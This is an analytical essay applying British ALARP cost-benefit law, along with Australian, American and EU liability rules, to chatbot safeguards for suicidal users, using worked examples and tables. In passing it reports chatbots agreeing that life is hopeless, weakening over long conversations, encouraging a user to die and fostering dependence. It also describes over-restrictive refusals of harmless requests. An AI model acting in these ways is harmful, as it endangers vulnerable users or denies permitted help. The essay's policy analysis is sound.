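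The argument for a hard stop is that the conversation itself can be the hazard. Safeguards weaken as it gets longer, and a model that has spent two hours agreeing that life is hopeless may go on to produce something worse. Ending the conversation prevents that. Supporters can also cite one of the best-established findings in suicide prevention, that making it harder to act saves lives. In a 2015 review, Jane Pirkis and colleagues combined studies of places where many suicides happen. Physical restrictions at these places cut deaths by about 90%, while measures that encouraged people to seek help and measures that made it more likely somebody would step in each cut them by about half. People who are stopped don't simply try again elsewhere. Of 515 people police had stopped at one American site, more than 90% had not died by suicide when Richard Seiden followed them up decades later.

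The evidence on barriers applies well to refusing to provide dangerous information, which also puts an obstacle between a person and an attempt, but it applies poorly to ending a conversation. A barrier removes an opportunity to die and leaves the person's relationships intact. Ending the conversation may cut off a relationship and leave the opportunity in place. Someone who has just confided in the only listener they trust could experience this as another rejection, late at night when nobody else is awake. They may also turn to a less careful chatbot.

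A provider can get most of the benefit of a hard stop without cutting anyone off. If the danger comes from the accumulated conversation, the provider can move the user to a safer model without carrying that conversation over. The new model would receive a short note of the warning signs, much like the safety summaries OpenAI already uses, but not the role-play or the hours of mutual agreement. It could then refuse to continue the old subject but keep talking until the user has reached another person. No published trial has compared this with a hard stop. A provider could first test the comparison on simulated users, since randomly cutting off real people in a crisis would be hard to justify.

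Withdrawing a model raises the same question for thousands of users at once. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it for paying customers within days, after users protested that they had lost a friend. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that could have been some 800,000 people. After Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users reacted much as if they were in mourning, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources.

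These reactions show that withdrawal is risky. They are also evidence of the dependence that made withdrawal necessary, and more users would probably become dependent if the provider waited. Advance notice, a gradual reduction in use and extra support for the heaviest users would make withdrawal safer.

### Which of these a provider could leave out

The judgements below assume a chatbot with a large public audience that includes some teenagers.

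| Safeguard | Could a provider omit it? |
|---|---|
| Predicting users' ages | Not if any part of the service is unsafe for children |
| Identity checks for everyone | Yes for a general assistant, probably not for adult companions |
| Teenage settings | No |
| Ending companion chat for minors | Only with good evidence that its characters are safe for them |
| Parental alerts | Not if it knowingly serves teenagers |
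| Trusted contacts | Probably not |
| Human review before an alert | No, unless its software makes very few mistakes |
| Routine calls to emergency services | Yes, but not a procedure for immediate danger |
| Transfer to a counsellor | For now, if crisis lines lack the capacity |
| Break reminders | No, though they earn it little credit |
| Screening before use | Yes |
| Ending conversations about suicide | Yes, if it can move the user to a safer model |
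| Withdrawing a harmful model or character | Not once a safer replacement exists |

Settings for teenagers are the easiest to require, because a system prompt costs almost nothing and SAFE-Teen found large benefits. But a provider can't treat them as protection against suicide, because the prompt did not reduce the relevant failures. The provider would need to fix those by training and testing the model itself.

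The verdict on alerts is less certain. Their benefit is unproven and few people sign up. But a provider that already detects crises has most of the system it needs, and an adult who names a contact has accepted the loss of privacy, so it would be hard to call the remaining sacrifice grossly disproportionate. A provider should offer the feature during sign-up, when most users are well, rather than leave it in a settings menu. Parental alerts also need the protections against abuse, and a provider that couldn't supply them could reasonably argue for letting teenagers choose another adult instead.

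A provider that doesn't transfer users to crisis lines because the lines are full should at least have asked them about their capacity. If a line says it could take 200 more people a week with funding, the provider can no longer cite lack of capacity and has to show that the funding would cost grossly more than the help is worth.

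## Weighing the cost of a further safeguard against the risk

A formal cost-benefit analysis can help with decisions that common sense can't settle, such as whether to pay a crisis line to take more callers. This would probably do some good, but it would cost a lot, and nobody knows how many deaths it would prevent.

The assessor divides the yearly cost of the safeguard by the yearly value of the harm it prevents, and compares this ratio with the disproportion factor. To value the harm, the assessor uses the value of preventing a fatality, the sum used in official appraisals for a risk reduction that should, on average, prevent one death. If a safeguard costs £10 million for each death it prevents and the official value is £2 million, the ratio is 5. The provider would have to adopt the safeguard if the disproportion factor were 10, but not if it were 2.

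### Choosing the disproportion factor

HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis list rules of thumb for how far a safeguard's costs can exceed its benefits. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which allowed costs of up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account.

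Others who apply the test use similar numbers. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major industrial hazards, sets the factor at 1 or possibly 2 for risks that are almost broadly acceptable, and at 10 or more for risks that are close to unacceptable. Between the two, inspectors use their judgement. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the trade association for pipeline operators, recommends 10 for any member that hasn't set its own figure. It also describes the rule in Ireland, where the energy regulator requires at least 2 and expects a robust justification for anything below 10.

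The right factor for a chatbot depends on whose risk the assessor looks at. HSE's major-hazard inspectors consider the hypothetical people at greatest risk, so a provider can't choose a factor of 1 or 2 by averaging the risk over all its users. On the earlier middle estimate, someone who stays in the exposed group all year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying because of the chatbot. That is HSE's limit for the public, so the factor should be 10. On the low estimate, the chance is 1 in 100,000, and a factor of 3 to 5 seems reasonable.

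The high estimate, 1 in 1,000, is far into the unacceptable region, where no factor applies. According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's checklist, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. The provider would have to reduce the risk whatever the cost, or withdraw the service from the people in danger.

### What counts as sacrifice

Staff and computing are the simplest costs to count. The provider can include the cost of building, running and maintaining the safeguard and of training people to use it, but not money it would have spent anyway. If it already runs detection software to catch fraud, only the extra cost of detecting crises counts. It must also use the cost of an adequate version of the safeguard, not a luxurious one.

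Delay also counts against a safeguard, for example if a second check slows every reply or adding the safeguard holds up the launch of a new model. But under the draft checklist, a factory operator that complains about lost production should consider doing the work during planned maintenance. A provider could similarly add a safeguard to its next scheduled release.

Lost privacy is harder to deal with, because users bear it. The draft checklist excludes costs to members of the public, which would leave privacy out. But HSE explained in its 2001 guidance that it includes consumers' losses of convenience and choice when it weighs up its own regulations. If human responders wrongly read 5,000 conversations a week, or 260,000 a year, those intrusions would add £2.6 million a year to the sacrifice at £10 each, and £13 million at £50 each. Nobody knows the right price, so an assessor should report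 the number of intrusions separately rather than include a guess in the total.

Some safeguards also take help away from people who need it, for example by restricting a user who was calming down by talking. If that puts someone's life at risk, the assessor should subtract the risk from the benefit rather than add it to the cost. Suppose a £12 million safeguard prevents 3 deaths a year but causes 2.9. At £2 million per death, the net benefit is £200,000 and the ratio of cost to benefit is 60, so with a factor of 10 the provider may omit the safeguard. Adding the 2.9 deaths to the cost instead would give £17.8 million against £6 million, a ratio of about 3, and the provider would have to spend £12 million to prevent a net 0.1 deaths a year. This happens because the factor multiplies only the benefit, so a death counted as a cost gets a tenth of the weight of a death prevented.

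The provider's ability to pay is not a factor in weighing the cost of a safeguard, which HSE says treats duty-holders equally. The provider also can't include the cost of protecting its reputation. By the same logic, HSE doesn't require duty-holders to deduct savings they might expect from better publicity or fewer damages claims.

### Lost revenue from lower engagement

Whether lost revenue counts as a cost is open to dispute. Suppose the example provider earns £10 a year from each user, or £100 million in total, and a limit on long sessions cuts its revenue by 5%. The loss would be £5 million a year, probably far more than the cost of writing the software.

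A provider could argue that lost conversation counts as a cost, since HSE lets a factory count lasting production losses when a safeguard slows it down, and a chatbot company produces conversation. The draft checklist allows providers to count this loss. A rule that ignored it would treat a safeguard that annoys every user as if it had no drawbacks.

HSE normally bases costs on the economic resources a measure uses up. When a user cancels a subscription and spends the money on something else, the provider loses revenue, but that loss doesn't use up economic resources. A more serious objection to counting lost revenue as a cost is that some of it may come from the hazard itself. If a safeguard works by helping dependent users spend less time with a chatbot, the fall in engagement is its intended effect. Counting that lost revenue as a sacrifice would give the companies with the most dependent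 users the strongest case against adopting the safeguard.

Companies could also bias the analysis by counting lost revenue selectively. UKOPA (2025) noted that lost business, market share and reputation can be the dominant factor in some analyses. A provider could count the subscriptions it would lose by adding a safeguard but omit those it would lose after a well-publicised death.

The fairest approach is to count as a cost the revenue lost from users whom the safeguard drives away by mistake, but not the revenue lost from the use it is meant to reduce. No court has ruled on this, so the assessor should show the result with and without the disputed revenue.

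### A worked example with human responders

The example provider is considering a team of trained people who would join a conversation when its software flagged a user as being in danger. The team would cost £12 million a year, enough for about 240 staff at £50,000 each. With the second check described earlier, the software would raise about 17,800 alerts a week. The staff could spend roughly half an hour on each alert, before allowing for holidays and night shifts.

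Each death prevented is valued here at an illustrative £2 million. At a factor of 1, the provider must hire the team if it would prevent at least 6 deaths a year, because 6 × £2 million equals the team's £12 million cost. The threshold falls to 3 deaths a year at a factor of 2 and to 0.6 at a factor of 10.

A more up-to-date value lowers these thresholds. HSE's benchmark in 2001 was about £1 million, which it took from road safety appraisals. UKOPA adjusts that for retail price inflation to about £2.5 million and tells its members to treat this as a minimum. UKOPA's number is an industry figure, but it should be close to a current official one, because the transport department's value was already a little over £2 million in the early 2020s.

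Non-fatal harm lowers them further. Suppose that for every death the team prevents, it also prevents 20 suicide attempts, of which 5 would have caused serious injuries and 15 slight ones. The 2004 checklist valued a serious injury at about 11% of a death and a slight one at just under 1%. Applied to £2.5 million, those proportions give £280,000 and £22,000:

- Serious injuries: 5 × £280,000 = £1.4 million
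- Slight injuries: 15 × £22,000 = £0.33 million
- Total benefit for each death prevented: £2.5 million + £1.73 million = £4.23 million

The table shows how many deaths a year the team must prevent before the provider has to hire it.

| Disproportion factor | At £2 million | At £2.5 million | At £2.5 million, with non-fatal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

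The earlier middle estimate of the chatbot's whole contribution was 1.5 deaths a year, within a range of 0.15 to 15. If the middle estimate is right, no team could meet the thresholds for a factor of 1, because they all exceed 1.5 deaths a year. At a factor of 10, a team would have to prevent between 19% and 40% of the 1.5 deaths, depending on the column.

Nobody has measured what share a team like this would prevent. If it were a third, the ratios of cost to benefit would be:

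| Estimate of the chatbot's contribution | Deaths prevented | Ratio at £2 million | Ratio at £2.5 million, with non-fatal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.15 deaths a year) | 0.05 | 120 | 57 |
| Middle (1.5) | 0.5 | 12 | 5.7 |
| High (15) | 5 | 1.2 | 0.57 |

The provider can reject the team on the low estimate and must hire it on the high one. On the middle estimate, the ratio is just above 10 under the first valuation and well below 10 under the second, so the decision depends on how the assessor values injuries.

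HSE expects duty-holders to test such a result by varying the inputs, particularly when they want to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. Under the draft checklist, if an input could be wrong by a factor of three and the duty-holder hasn't used the extreme value, a ratio less than three times the disproportion factor is not a compelling reason to reject the measure. Here the true number of deaths could be ten times the middle estimate, so a ratio of 12 is far too low to justify rejecting the team. The provider would need a ratio above 100.

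Using the worst case may be too harsh, since HSE's major-hazard inspectors work from "cautious best estimates" rather than the worst case. A provider could instead use the average of the three estimates, 5.55 deaths a year. Preventing a third of those deaths would save 1.85 lives a year, worth £3.7 million at the lower valuation, so the cost would be about 3 times the benefit. At a disproportion factor of 10, the provider would still have to hire the team, even if the team prevented only 11% of the deaths.

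The provider should also ask whether a smaller team would prevent most of the deaths. Suppose that £3 million would pay for a team that handles only the most urgent alerts, and that this team would prevent 0.3 of the 0.5 deaths on the middle estimate. Its ratio is 5. The other £9 million would prevent 0.2 deaths, at a ratio of 22.5. At a factor of 10, the provider must hire the small team and may leave out the rest, even though the full team has a ratio of 12. A provider that costs only the most expensive version of a safeguard can therefore wrongly reject a cheaper version that it should adopt.

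These figures exclude the 75 deaths a year that would occur in the exposed group even if the chatbot had no effect. Human responders might prevent some of those too, and preventing just 3 would be enough by itself to meet the threshold for a factor of 2. Under the draft checklist, all the benefits of a measure count, including reductions in other risks, but section 3 of the 1974 Act covers only risks that arise from how the provider runs its business. A strict reading of the Act would leave out a person whose despair had nothing to do with the chatbot. That reading is hard to apply to someone who told only the chatbot about their despair, because the service's failure to act on what they said may be part of the risk.

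### A cheap safeguard with weak evidence

Hardly any chatbots ask users what puts them off calling a crisis line, and nobody has shown that asking saves lives. Suppose it costs £50,000 a year for clinicians to write the questions and engineers to test them on each new model. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the safeguard has to prevent one death every 40 years for its benefit to equal its cost. If the cost may be up to twice the benefit, one every 80 years is enough, and if it may be up to ten times the benefit, one every 400 years is enough.

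No study could detect an effect that small, so waiting for proof would mean never adopting the safeguard. The assessor has to rely on judgement instead. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the questions work, and they would prevent 5% of the extra deaths if they did, the expected reduction in those deaths is 0.5%.

| Estimate of extra deaths a year | Expected benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.15) | £1,500 | 33 |
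| Middle (1.5) | £15,000 | 3.3 |
| Average of the three (5.55) | £55,500 | 0.9 |

The provider should therefore ask the questions unless it has good evidence for the low estimate. Even with that evidence, it would have to consider whether a sentence in the system prompt could have the same effect for £5,000, which would reduce the ratio to 3.3.

This reasoning could justify almost any cheap idea, and a provider can't add them all. Fifty such safeguards would cost £2.5 million a year and fill the system prompt with instructions that might interfere with one another. Their benefits also overlap. Two safeguards that would each prevent 40% of deaths alone would together prevent 64%, not 80%, if they worked independently. The assessor should compare combinations of safeguards as well as test each one separately, and drop an idea once the others have removed most of the risk it was meant to reduce.

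### When a safeguard moves the risk to other people

HSE gives the example of a factory that replaces a large storage tank with drums. The neighbours are safer because less of the dangerous substance is in one place, but the workers who change the drums are in more danger. The factory must weigh the added risk to its workers against the benefit to its neighbours, but only to the extent that it controls the added risk.

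If the example provider transferred thousands of users to a crisis line that had no spare staff, it might prevent 3 deaths among its own users while longer queues led to 1 death among other callers. With a net benefit of 2 deaths prevented instead of 3, the ratio of cost to benefit for a £12 million safeguard would rise from 2 to 3, so the provider would still have to adopt it at a factor of 10 but no longer at a factor of 2. The provider can partly control this risk, because it decides how many people to send and whether to pay for more counsellors. It also controls the risk to its own staff, whose mental health may suffer if they read about suicide all day.

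HSE says a railway company doesn't have to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, because too many things outside the company's control affect that choice. A chatbot provider might argue that a safeguard would drive users to a rival with no safeguards. On HSE's reasoning, that is normally a matter for the government and not an excuse for the provider. But if the provider cuts someone off in the middle of a crisis, its own conduct causes the resulting distress.

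### What precaution requires when the effect is unknown

HSE invokes the precautionary principle if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and the evidence is too uncertain to assess the risk with confidence. A plausible account of how the harm would happen can count as good reason. Chatbots seem to meet both conditions, because the lawsuits describe several plausible ways a chatbot could contribute to a death, and estimates of how often this happens differ by a factor of a hundred.

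For major hazards, HSE then expects duty-holders to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight, even if a calculation can't confirm they are worth the money. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), guidance for government departments, similarly says that a lack of conclusive evidence should not prevent proportionate action against a serious threat. HSE also suggests planning for a range of credible scenarios, from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one. For the example provider, that would mean giving real weight to the high estimate of 15 deaths.

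Precaution works well when a safeguard might do nothing, as with the extra questions about crisis lines, but it is much less helpful when the safeguard might do harm. Suppose that ending conversations about suicide is equally likely to prevent 2 deaths a year or to cause 2. The expected benefit is zero, and because the measure costs almost nothing, the disproportion factor doesn't affect the decision. A provider could describe either ending these conversations or continuing them as cautious.

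When part of a safeguard is dangerous, the provider should look for a version without that part, such as moving the user to a safer model, and test it before using it on everyone. It shouldn't wait for perfect evidence, because letting the conversations continue is itself an untested policy. HSE accepts that a long and thorough search that finds no sign of harm is some evidence of safety, but a provider can't rely on this if it has never looked.

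### Using cost to remove an existing safeguard

Safety engineers call it "reverse ALARP" when a duty-holder uses a cost argument to remove a safeguard it already has. Suppose a provider pays £3 million a year for a safeguard that prevents harm worth £1 million. At a disproportion factor of 2, the law would not have required the provider to adopt the safeguard, so the provider might conclude that it is free to remove it.

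One argument for that conclusion is that the risk and the yearly cost are the same whether the provider is adding the safeguard or removing it. Another is that a rule making every safeguard permanent would penalise companies for trying new ones. Against it, HSE takes a duty-holder's present position as the starting point and wants to maintain standards wherever possible. It tells its major-hazard inspectors that relaxing a safeguard should be exceptional, and that they can't accept an option that protects people less just because it is much cheaper. The provider has already paid to build the safeguard, so it can count only the running costs it would save. By operating the safeguard, it has also shown that doing so is practicable.

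HSE allows a duty-holder to relax its safeguards if the hazard proves much less dangerous than expected. A duty-holder may also drop a higher standard it set for itself, but only to return to one that HSE accepts as ALARP. HSE hasn't recognised any such standard for chatbots, so a provider that drops a safeguard can't be sure whether that safeguard was optional or legally required.

OpenAI's plan to relax ChatGPT's restrictions is a good test of these rules. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. ChatGPT would soon be able to have a personality more like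 GPT-4o's, and from December verified adults would be able to use it for erotica. The next day he added that OpenAI was not loosening any of its mental health policies.

Altman complained that the restrictions spoiled ChatGPT for healthy users. That treats the sacrifice a safeguard imposes as a reason to remove it, so the announcement was partly reverse ALARP. But he also claimed that better safeguards had replaced the restrictions, and HSE would accept the change if the new safeguards were at least as effective. The announcement contained no figures, and the 65% fall in poor replies that OpenAI estimated later that month didn't show that injuries had fallen. The company's harder tests in 2026 also cast doubt on how well the new safeguards worked in long conversations.

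OpenAI could reasonably stop refusing harmless requests from adults who showed no sign of distress, because those refusals protected hardly anyone. Allowing erotica for verified adults was reasonable only if children were kept out, so it needed an age check with a known and low error rate. The new personality was the hardest change to justify, because a model designed to recover what users missed about GPT-4o might also revive their dependence on it. Under HSE's approach, OpenAI should have tested for renewed dependence and published the results before the launch.

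### Whether "gross" belongs in the test

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, Lord Mance called gross disproportion an unjustified gloss on the statute. If he was right, the disproportion factor is close to 1. That would hardly affect the £50,000 safeguard, but it would change the answer for a team of human responders. At £2 million per death, the team would have to prevent 6 deaths a year instead of 0.6 to justify its cost, which is impossible on the middle estimate. A provider that wanted to refuse the team would therefore have good reason to cite *Baker*.

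Lawyers disagree about whether the remark binds other courts. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) calls the case law inconsistent, because judges at first asked only whether precautions were disproportionate, while some later required gross disproportion. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, a health and safety magazine article, notes that the Law Lords could have explained "reasonably practicable" in *R v Chargot* but did not. Lord Hope did say in that case that the 1974 Act was not meant to impose "wholly unreasonable" burdens.

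The Taskforce thinks the test has come to demand ever lower risks for negligible benefits. In one of its examples, developers added expensive air filters to a reactor design, which cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The Taskforce proposes a test of proportion that would also take into account whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. A chatbot provider could use that point to defend late-night conversations that many lonely people value. The UK government has instead promised to define gross disproportion for nuclear employers, so the phrase will probably stay in use.

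The Taskforce's complaint is fair when the risk is already tiny, but HSE already deals with that by lowering the factor to 1 or 2. The better argument for keeping a higher factor for larger risks is that the people estimating the costs and benefits usually work for the company that would have to pay. They know what staff and computers cost, while the benefit is uncertain and easy to understate. A factor above 1 partly corrects for this. Until a court or Parliament settles the matter, a provider would be unwise to rely on *Baker*, because HSE still applies the stricter test.

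### Objections to putting a price on lives

Many people find it offensive to weigh a teenager's death against a sum of money, partly because they mistake the value of preventing a fatality for the price of a person. HSE explains that a value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would spend £1 million and, on average, one fewer of them would die, though nobody would know in advance who that would be. HSE adds that the figure has nothing to do with the value that society or a court might put on a particular life.

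A provider that refuses to name a figure still makes the choice. If it spends £12 million on responders and stops there, it has implicitly decided that preventing the next death isn't worth another million. The figures are also more generous than they look. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the provider must be ready to spend up to £20 million to prevent one death.

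A stronger objection is that the figure comes from road safety. It reflects what ordinary people would give up for safer roads, whereas a suicidal user in a crisis might say they would pay nothing to stay alive, then be very glad a month later that they survived. An assessor should therefore use the value that people give when they are well. HSE also accepts higher values for deaths that people particularly dread, and in 2001 it doubled the figure for cancer. It set no higher value for suicide or for children. Doubling the value would halve every threshold in the worked example, so an assessor should at least try it.

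The calculation also doesn't account for fairness. A safeguard might cost every user £1.20 a year and protect only 15,000 of them, and most users might rather keep the money. HSE's framework partly addresses this by limiting the risk anyone should have to bear, however much money it would save to leave them in danger.

### How easily the inputs can be steered

Two assessors can start from the same middle estimate of 1.5 deaths a year and reach very different results, even if neither uses an obviously unreasonable number.

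| Input | Assessor who hopes to reject the team | Assessor who hopes to require it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | £12 million, plus £5 million in lost revenue | £8 million for a leaner team |
| Share of deaths prevented | 20% | 50% |
| Value for each death prevented | £2 million | £4.23 million, with non-fatal harm |
| Ratio of cost to benefit | 28 | 2.5 |

At a factor of 10, the first provider may omit the team, but the second must hire it. The assessors could push the results further apart by changing how long they assume the safeguard will last. UKOPA typically spreads the cost of protecting a pipeline over 40 years. Chatbots change so quickly that a provider could honestly assume its detection software will last either one year or five. If the software cost £3 million, the yearly cost would be £3 million under the first assumption and £600,000 under the second.

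HM Treasury says that such techniques should aid judgement, not replace it, and HSE likewise doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument. The analysis is still useful if the assessor states how many deaths the team would have to prevent to be worth its cost at each factor, rather than claiming a ratio of 12 or 5.7. The assessor can then ask clinicians and people who have been suicidal whether preventing that many deaths seems likely. A provider can hide a guess about effectiveness inside a ratio, but would find it much harder to persuade clinicians that 240 trained people would fail to save one life every two years.

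## Showing that enough has been done

A provider may have to defend its choice of safeguards to a court, a regulator or a bereaved family. How difficult this is depends partly on who bears the burden of proof, because the evidence about chatbots is so thin that the party with that burden will often lose.

### Britain puts the burden on the accused

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is an exception to the usual rule that the prosecution must prove every part of a criminal offence. Once a prosecutor has shown that a duty-holder exposed someone to a risk, it is "for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. An MP asked the government to reverse this rule in 1975. According to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, the minister Harold Walker refused because defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of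 their duty.

The accused has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. A jury can therefore convict a company while still having a reasonable doubt about its guilt. If jurors thought there was a 60% chance that a chatbot provider could reasonably have done more, they would have to convict it, though they would have to acquit it under the usual criminal standard.

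The Court of Appeal considered whether this was fair in *R v Davies*, after a reversing digger crushed a subcontractor to death. It accepted that section 40 limits the presumption of innocence, but found this justified. The duty-holder had chosen to enter a regulated business, and the prosecution still had to prove the exposure to risk. The defendant would know the facts and, in complicated cases, might be the only one with the relevant expertise. The court also noted that Mr Davies did not face prison.

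Parliament removed that last reason in 2008, when it introduced prison sentences of up to two years. In the Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a nursing home company and one of its directors, who faced trial over the death of a resident burned by scalding bath water, tried to have *Davies* reconsidered. Their lawyers argued that HSE now has ample investigative powers, that both sides call expert witnesses anyway, and that nobody should go to prison if the jury is unsure. The court refused permission to appeal because the House of Lords had approved *Davies*, even after the change in sentencing.

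These objections are serious, especially for an individual director, but they are weaker for a company that runs a chatbot. An inspector can demand the company's documents, but its staff may be the only people who know why they set a detection threshold where they did, or what drawbacks a lower one would have had.

### Australia puts it on the prosecutor

Baiada, an Australian poultry company, hired contractors to catch chickens and drive them to its plant. In 2005 an unlicensed forklift driver was moving a stack of crates when another stack fell and killed a lorry driver. Baiada argued that it had relied on experienced contractors. In *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012), the High Court of Australia quashed the company's conviction and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge should have told the jury that the prosecution had to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that hiring those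 contractors was not enough.

The court added that to prove a breach, a prosecutor must show that a further step was reasonably practicable, not just that the company could have taken it and that it might have helped. An app builder that rents its model could similarly argue in its defence that it relied on a developer who knew far more about suicide risk. In Australia the prosecutor would have to prove that this reliance was inadequate, while in Britain the app builder would have to prove that it was adequate.

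New South Wales, unlike other Australian states, used to follow the British rule, as Mondaq's *OHS prosecutions an allegation of failure to ensure safety is not enough* explains. Even there, the prosecutor had to identify the measure the defendant should have taken. In the 2010 *Kirk* case, the High Court quashed the convictions of a company and its director because the prosecutor had not done so. Safety Solutions' *High Court decision means fundamental changes to OHS prosecutions in NSW* reports that this denied the company a proper chance to show that the measure was impracticable. The same principle would be fair to a chatbot provider, which can hardly answer a charge that its chatbot should have been safer unless the charge names a specific measure, such as suspending a role-play when the user mentioned suicide.

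### Major-hazard sites must make their case in advance

The operator of a large British chemical site has to send HSE a safety report, even if nothing has gone wrong. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, reduced the operator's task to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator lists further measures that could reduce the risk, then adopts each one or justifies leaving it out.

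A team of HSE assessors decides whether the answers are good enough. It expects more detail as the risk gets closer to the intolerable region, and it may raise the disproportion factor if many children or hospital patients are nearby. The great advantage of this arrangement is that an outsider checks the reasoning without waiting for someone to die, but it requires a regulator with enough expert staff to notice a bad argument. No British law appears to require a chatbot provider to submit such a report.

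### American families must prove fault or defect

In an American civil claim, the injured person or their family must normally show that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm. They need only show that each point is more likely true than not. Causation is still hard to show when the user was already suicidal.

Once a lawsuit is under way, the family can demand internal documents, which may include test results and staff warnings. But this helps only people who sue, and a settlement may keep the documents from everyone else. According to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children. The group also notes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A family that proves its case against a bankrupt company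 may recover very little.

### The EU makes the claimant's burden lighter

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but need not prove carelessness. The damage can include medically recognised harm to psychological health. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users.

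Mondaq's *Defective by design* points out that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them, and that this has long defeated claims. Under the Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product is defective.

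A family with a transcript of a chatbot encouraging a user to die could ask for the provider's test results, earlier complaints and anonymised records of similar replies. If technical complexity made the defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the family would only have to show that it was likely. Once they had established the defect, the court would presume that the defect caused the harm if the harm was typical of that kind of defect. The provider could try to rebut each presumption, for example with evidence that the user was in grave danger for other reasons.

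A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer still controls the product after launch, this includes knowledge that emerges while it has control. A chatbot provider that can update its model therefore has to keep up with research, and it is not excused if the defect comes from a missing safety update. It also can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

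The Directive may help families less than it first appears. Its preamble says that information is not a product, so a provider may argue that the harm came from the chatbot's words rather than its software. National parliaments must also put the rules into their own law. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a German press release, reports that the Bundestag passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December.

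The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### Who loses when nobody knows

The table assumes that the evidence on the disputed point is evenly balanced.

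| Arrangement | Who loses? |
|---|---|
| British prosecution under section 3 | The provider, on whether it could reasonably have done more |
| Australian prosecution | The prosecutor |
| Safety report for a British chemical site | The operator, who must do more or produce better evidence |
| American civil claim | The family |
| EU product liability claim | The family, unless a presumption applies |

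The burden of proof could decide a case about the £12 million team of human responders. Because the chatbot might contribute to anything from 0.15 to 15 deaths a year, an Australian prosecutor could hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt that the team was reasonably practicable, and a British provider would have nearly as much trouble proving that it was not. The burden would make little difference in a case about a £50 correction to a known fault.

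A good reason to put the burden of proof on chatbot providers is that they hold the logs, test results and cost figures, while a family may have only one transcript from one phone. Only the provider can find out how many other users received the same reply and what it would have cost to prevent it. If the family has to prove everything, a provider may benefit from never investigating, but under section 40 missing evidence counts against the provider.

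But the provider doesn't know how its chatbot affects the death rate either, so the reasoning in *Davies* applies much better to costs and test results than to lives saved. A court could deal with this by accepting cautious estimates from a provider that had made a real effort to improve them.

### Would heavier liability make chatbots worse?

Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that holding providers liable could backfire. Providers can't prevent every suicide, so they will be blamed for some conversations. The easiest way to protect themselves legally is to push a crisis line at the first hint of distress or cut the conversation off. Either could shame users or stop them from confiding. Providers would also invest less in detecting suicidal users, since better detection could create legal risk.

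Techdirt supports this with a precedent from the early internet. In *Stratton Oakmont v Prodigy*, an American court held an online service responsible for a user's post partly because the service moderated its message boards. A company could then reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider similar protection for chatbot providers.

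The fear that providers will behave defensively is reasonable, but it applies mainly to laws that punish them for bad outcomes. None of the arrangements above makes a provider liable merely because a user died after talking to its chatbot. Under ALARP, a provider would have to justify abruptly cutting off suicidal users, because doing so may create a risk. The fear is more justified under the EU's rules, where a careful provider can still be liable for a defect.

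The *Prodigy* problem arises when a company is liable only for what it knows, which gives it an incentive not to find out. A duty that covers what the provider ought to have known removes most of that incentive. A provider that switched off its detection software would still have to explain why keeping it on was not reasonably practicable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and require companies to test their chatbots for risks to minors and publish the results. A careful provider would then have evidence to rely on before anyone was hurt. The group also argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments that no longer suit their business.

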